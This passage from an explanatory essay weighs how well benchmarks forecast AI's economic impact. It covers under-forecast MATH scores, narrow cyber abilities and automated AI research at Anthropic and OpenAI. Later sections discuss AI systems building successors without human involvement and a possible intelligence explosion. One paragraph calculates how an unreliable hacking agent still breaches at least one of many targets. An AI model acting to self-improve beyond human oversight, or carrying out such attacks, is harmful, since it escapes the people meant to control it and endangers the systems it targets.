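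His remark drew a conclusion about a whole occupation from one task. Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) followed radiologists in Vancouver and found that they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI had taken over all of that work without using any of their time, each radiologist could have done about 1.6 times as much. With a fixed number of patients, hospitals would have needed about a third fewer radiologists. That would have been a huge change, but not a reason to stop training them. Demand for scans also grew.

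### Forecasts that expected too little

MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems, and in 2021 the best model solved 6.9% of them. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score in later years. They expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasts were so high. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022, three years ahead of the forecast, and OpenAI reported about 95% for its o1 model in September 2024.

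The low starting score probably contributed to the mistake, because near the bottom of a test, a large improvement in ability adds few points. The forecasters expected the odds of a model solving a typical problem to roughly double in the first year, but they grew nearly fourteenfold. The same forecasters overestimated progress on another test in the contest, which measured whether image classifiers could resist deliberately misleading pictures. They predicted a score of 70.4%, and the actual score was 66.6%.

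The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern when it looked back at four AI questions from its 2022 forecasting tournament. The questions covered MATH, two other benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts in the field had given the actual results a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, had given them 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance of happening by then and superforecasters 2.3%. In 2026 the institute judged that the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

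Steinhardt's forecasters and the tournament's participants underestimated how soon AI would pass a test, while IBM and Hinton overestimated what passing a test would lead to. The first mistake can lead to the second, because a forecaster who gave a score too low a probability will be astonished when AI achieves it and may then overestimate how well AI can do jobs.

Google, for example, trained Minerva further on scientific papers and web pages full of mathematics. Anyone who had thought a 50% score very unlikely needed to revise their view of how fast such training could raise scores, but had much less reason to think that accountants would soon lose their jobs.

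A handful of famous cases can't show which error is more common. People remember Watson because it failed in an interesting way, and the institute could score only the questions it had asked. But these cases do show that routinely lowering or raising AI forecasts would have made some of them worse.

### When a narrow ability is enough

For some targets other than general economic competence, or something close to it, a narrow result is the better evidence. If a government wants to forecast attacks on computer systems, a test of finding and using software flaws might have a correlation of 0.8 with the target, and a broad index only 0.5. If the correlation between the two measures is still 0.6, the weights swap, with 0.78 on the narrow test and 0.03 on the broad index.

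An attacker also needs less reliability from an agent than an employer does. An agent with only a 5% chance of breaking into any one computer system has a 99.4% chance of getting into at least one of 100, if its chances are independent. Defenders can lower those odds by noticing the early attempts, and many attempts will share the same weakness. But the agent would still be dangerous to a bank, even though it would fail too often to be useful to most employers.

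Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its internal security because of preliminary evidence of Astra's cyber abilities. The company acted on this risk without waiting for evidence of general competence.

Narrow ability can also earn a lot of money. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where advanced AI pays off best. They consider it a mistake to build a benchmark around shares of GDP or a list of occupations. Their benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12% on it.

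That choice of fields makes sense for an investor who wants to predict AI companies' revenue, if Kan and colleagues are right about where it will come from, but it would be a poor choice for a labour ministry, which has to consider insurance clerks whether or not AI companies earn much from their field.

### Automated AI research

AI research could have wider consequences than any other narrow ability, because a system that was good at it could help build a better successor, which could do the next round of research faster. An intelligence explosion is a runaway version of this loop. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates at least a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Such a system wouldn't need to be able to run a payroll to have broad economic effects, if it could build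 a successor that could.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the claim that automating AI research would lead to general superintelligence. He notes that the industry has moved from seeking general intelligence to targeting coding and AI research. Automated researchers need some way to tell whether a new model is better. If they rely on tests with easily checked answers, they may produce models that excel at those tests but are only a little better at tasks such as dealing with an angry customer.

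Anthropic and OpenAI report that AI is doing a fast-growing share of their research. Anthropic said that its systems carried out 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site. Fortune reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In September OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

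These numbers measure how much the companies use AI, which can rise faster than the benefit they get from it. An agent that fails and starts again adds to the count of agent-workdays. At Anthropic, where Claude writes more than 80% of the code, human review of that code has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the companies' data to argue that a runaway loop isn't close. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the period as a whole. Based on Epoch's index, Naam would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed at that rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long.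 He admits that the comparison is rough because OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's. In his model, the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

Naam also points out that Anthropic's chart shows no research tasks that AI completed autonomously. This is consistent with the 26% figure, which counts tasks where the AI did most of the work while a person set the direction and could step in. Whether those tasks count as nearly automated depends on how hard the person's part is to replace, and the research agents that wrote two rejected conference papers suggest that it is hard.

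In September, Naam could also say that there was no sign of AI progress speeding up. METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November, has weakened that argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports its main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, as quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

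On a simple reading, that means Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times its old pace with AI's help and would have been about 1.2 times without it. The benefit came mainly from AI assisting people. So AI can speed up research considerably without being able to do it alone, and Naam's evidence about short unsupervised tasks doesn't rule that out.

METR had unusually good access for about 11 weeks, but outsiders can't check much of its work because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was helping. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly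 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These self-reports come from interviews and informal polls. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions, and programmers have misjudged their own speed before. Even if the 12-fold estimate were accurate for the work people gave to AI, the pace of progress only doubled.

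The argument about a runaway loop is still open. Noahpinion describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, in which models went from unreliable addition to solving famous open problems within about three years. Both fields reward persistence and let a system check its answers over thousands of attempts. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth towards infinite speed is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, though growth could still be faster than exponential. Much depends on how long each cycle of the loop takes, since even very clever researchers need time to train and test a new model.

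People who forecast AI progress revised their dates after METR's report, some by a lot. Mowshowitz objects in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months, so anyone who believed them had little left to learn from the report. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so they were right to change their minds more than he did.

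A forecast about paid work should discount the doubled pace further, because METR measured it on well-specified tasks. Suppose a forecaster thought general economic competence was two years away at the old pace. If all the remaining progress were on well-specified tasks, it would now take about 13 months. If half of it were, and the other half had to follow at the old pace, it would take about 18 months. Better results on freelance projects or on Epoch's staff tasks, measured with the same setup each time, would help show which estimate is closer.
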